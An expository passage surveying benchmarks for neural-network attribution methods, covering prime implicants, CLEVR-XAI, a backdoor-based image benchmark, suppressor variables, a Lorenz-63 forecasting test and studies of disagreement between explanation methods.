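Integrated gradients and Shapley values find the right pair if we sort the features by signed value. If we sort by absolute value, x₃ ranks first with the zero reference, but the coin-flip reference still gives the right pair. The z⁺ rule fails completely because the output bias is the only positive contribution to the score.

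Setting x₃ to 1 does count against an output of 1, so the negative values for x₃ aren't mistakes. The test treats x₃ as irrelevant because it defines relevance as helping to guarantee the output. RDE uses nearly the same definition, so it has an advantage here for the same reason as in the restoring test. There may also be more than one correct answer, as at (1, 1, 0), where {x₁, x₂} and {x₃} each guarantee the output.

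RDE's approach doesn't always do best on such tests, however. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared methods on networks that play the board game Connect Four. The networks could evaluate positions with some pieces hidden, so the methods didn't need made-up values for missing features. The test counted how many of the three most important pieces each method found. Shapley values estimated by sampling generally did better than a Frank–Wolfe search for small prime implicants. The definition of a prime implicant may be less suitable for this task, or the search may have missed the best sets. The count doesn't distinguish these possibilities, and it assumes that the network chose its move because of those three pieces.

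### Questions about computer-generated scenes

In 2022, Leila Arras and colleagues ran an experiment with CLEVR-XAI, their benchmark of questions about computer-generated scenes. A question might ask for the colour of the small sphere. The program that draws the scene records which pixels belong to the sphere, so these pixels serve as the correct explanation.

The benchmark has two main measures. The first is the share of positive relevance that falls on the correct object. The second takes the K most relevant pixels of the map, where K is the number of pixels the object covers, and counts how many lie on the object. Arras and colleagues compared ten methods, including LRP, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, and LRP with the z⁺ rule was among the best. They noted that some of their results contradicted earlier comparisons.

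The benchmark assumes that a network which answers correctly uses only the object in question. An accurate network plausibly does use that object, but to find the small sphere it also has to rule out the other shapes, so some relevance on them may be justified. Arras and colleagues allow for this with a second, more generous standard that accepts relevance on any object in the scene.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the map explains the answer, since the z⁺ maps of Sixt and Landgraf hardly changed when the answer changed.

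Training a network to rely on a known feature is a more direct way to know what it uses. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses networks with a backdoor, a small pattern that makes the network predict a chosen class whenever it appears in an image. A good map should highlight this pattern. The test replaces the highest-ranked pixels with those of the original image, without the pattern, and records whether the network stops predicting the chosen class. The replacement pixels reveal almost nothing about that class, which avoids the problem with the shape of the gap. But the network may have learned to recognise only part of the pattern, in which case a correct map would look incomplete.

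### Suppressor variables

Stefan Haufe and colleagues described a different kind of known answer in 2014, for linear models of brain recordings. Suppose that a sensor measures a signal s plus some noise n, and a second sensor measures only the noise:

x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n

The model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal perfectly. The second sensor is a suppressor variable. It contains no information about the signal by itself, but the model must subtract it to remove the noise from the first sensor.

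If s = 1 and n = 0.5, the input is (1.5, 0.5) and the score is 1. The gradient is (1, −1), which makes the two sensors look equally important. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a zero reference both give (1.5, −0.5). RDE must keep both sensors if it allows no distortion. A researcher who used any of these results to locate the signal's source would wrongly include the second sensor's location.

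For linear models, Haufe and colleagues proposed using the covariance of each feature with the model's output instead of the weights. In the example, if s and n are independent with variance 1, the covariances are 1 and 0, so the suppressor gets no importance.

In 2022, Rick Wilming, Haufe and colleagues turned this into a benchmark with artificial data whose statistical relationships are all linear and known. They counted a feature as important only if it was statistically associated with the quantity being predicted. Most of the methods they tested, which included LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, LIME and SHAP, couldn't distinguish such features from suppressors. In 2023 they derived formulas for a problem with two features and showed that most of the methods they studied give a suppressor nonzero importance when the noise in the features is correlated. In a related benchmark from the same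 year, which used nonlinear image problems, popular methods often did no better than random maps or simple edge detectors.

These results are a strong warning to scientists who use attributions to learn about their data, but they are much weaker evidence that the methods explain networks badly. The model in the example uses x₂, and its output changes by exactly 1 for each unit of x₂, so its predictions would become worse if the second sensor failed. An engineer looking for the cause would want an explanation that includes x₂, but the covariances would not show that the model uses it. The benchmark defines importance by the relationship between the features and the target, while attributions like integrated gradients describe the function the network computes.

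### A network that forecasts a known system

We can also train a network on a system whose equations are known. In an earlier benchmark, Mamalakis and colleagues used artificial data in which the output is a sum of separate contributions, one from each input, so the correct share of each input is clear. But integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on additive functions if they use the same reference, so we can't use a network that has learned the function well to choose between them.

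The variables of the Lorenz-63 system do interact, and Higgs and colleagues used it in 2026 to test seven methods. From the equations they calculated the exact derivatives of the true forecast, without using the network. They then built three references from these derivatives:

- the derivatives themselves, as the reference for plain gradients
- the derivatives multiplied by the current values, for gradient×input and LRP
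- the derivatives averaged along a path from the mean state, for integrated gradients and Shapley values

Each group of methods agreed best with its own reference. The attributions had the same sign as their matching reference in 90% to 100% of cases, compared with 65% to 76% for a reference that didn't match. This comparison excluded the smallest quarter of the reference values, where the sign means little. The difference was larger for the sizes of the attributions, which had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with matching references and 0.19 to 0.33 with the others. The exception was LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0, which applied the z⁺ principle in one layer and agreed less well with its group.

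This gives no overall ranking, because which method scores best depends on the reference chosen. The references also assume that the network has learned the true equations. A gradient is by definition the exact derivative of the network, so any difference from the physical derivative is an error in the network rather than in the explanation. Higgs and colleagues found the largest differences in the stable parts of the system, where errors grow slowly and a network can make good forecasts even with incorrect derivatives. Their comparison is therefore very useful for checking whether a forecasting model has learned realistic physics, but less useful for judging which method explains the model best.

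### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 usually applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They mostly looked at the top five to ten features and cared about which features these were, their order and their signs. All but one thought the numerical scores were not comparable between methods.

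Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the common features that have the same position in both rankings. If one explanation ranks a, b, c highest and another ranks b, a, d, their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 0.

They compared LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient×input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on four datasets:

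- On COMPAS, which has seven features describing criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants.
- Disagreement was generally stronger on a dataset of loan applicants with 20 features.
- On news texts, where they compared the top 11 words, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. The feature agreement between gradients and gradient×input was 0.61.
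- On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were large segments of the image. For single pixels, the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

Feature agreement has to be compared with chance. COMPAS has seven features, so any two sets of five share at least three, and two random sets have an average feature agreement of 0.71. A moderately high value on COMPAS means little. On the news texts, 11 words were about a quarter of the average length, so chance would give only about 0.25, and 0.61 is well above that.

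On COMPAS, gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient×input with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Higgs and colleagues found a similar division in 2026 with a different network and different data. The division reflects the fact that gradients and SmoothGrad measure how the score responds to changes in the features, while the other two methods divide the score among the features.

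Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it. But in 86% of responses about how they resolve such conflicts, they named an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or said they didn't know.
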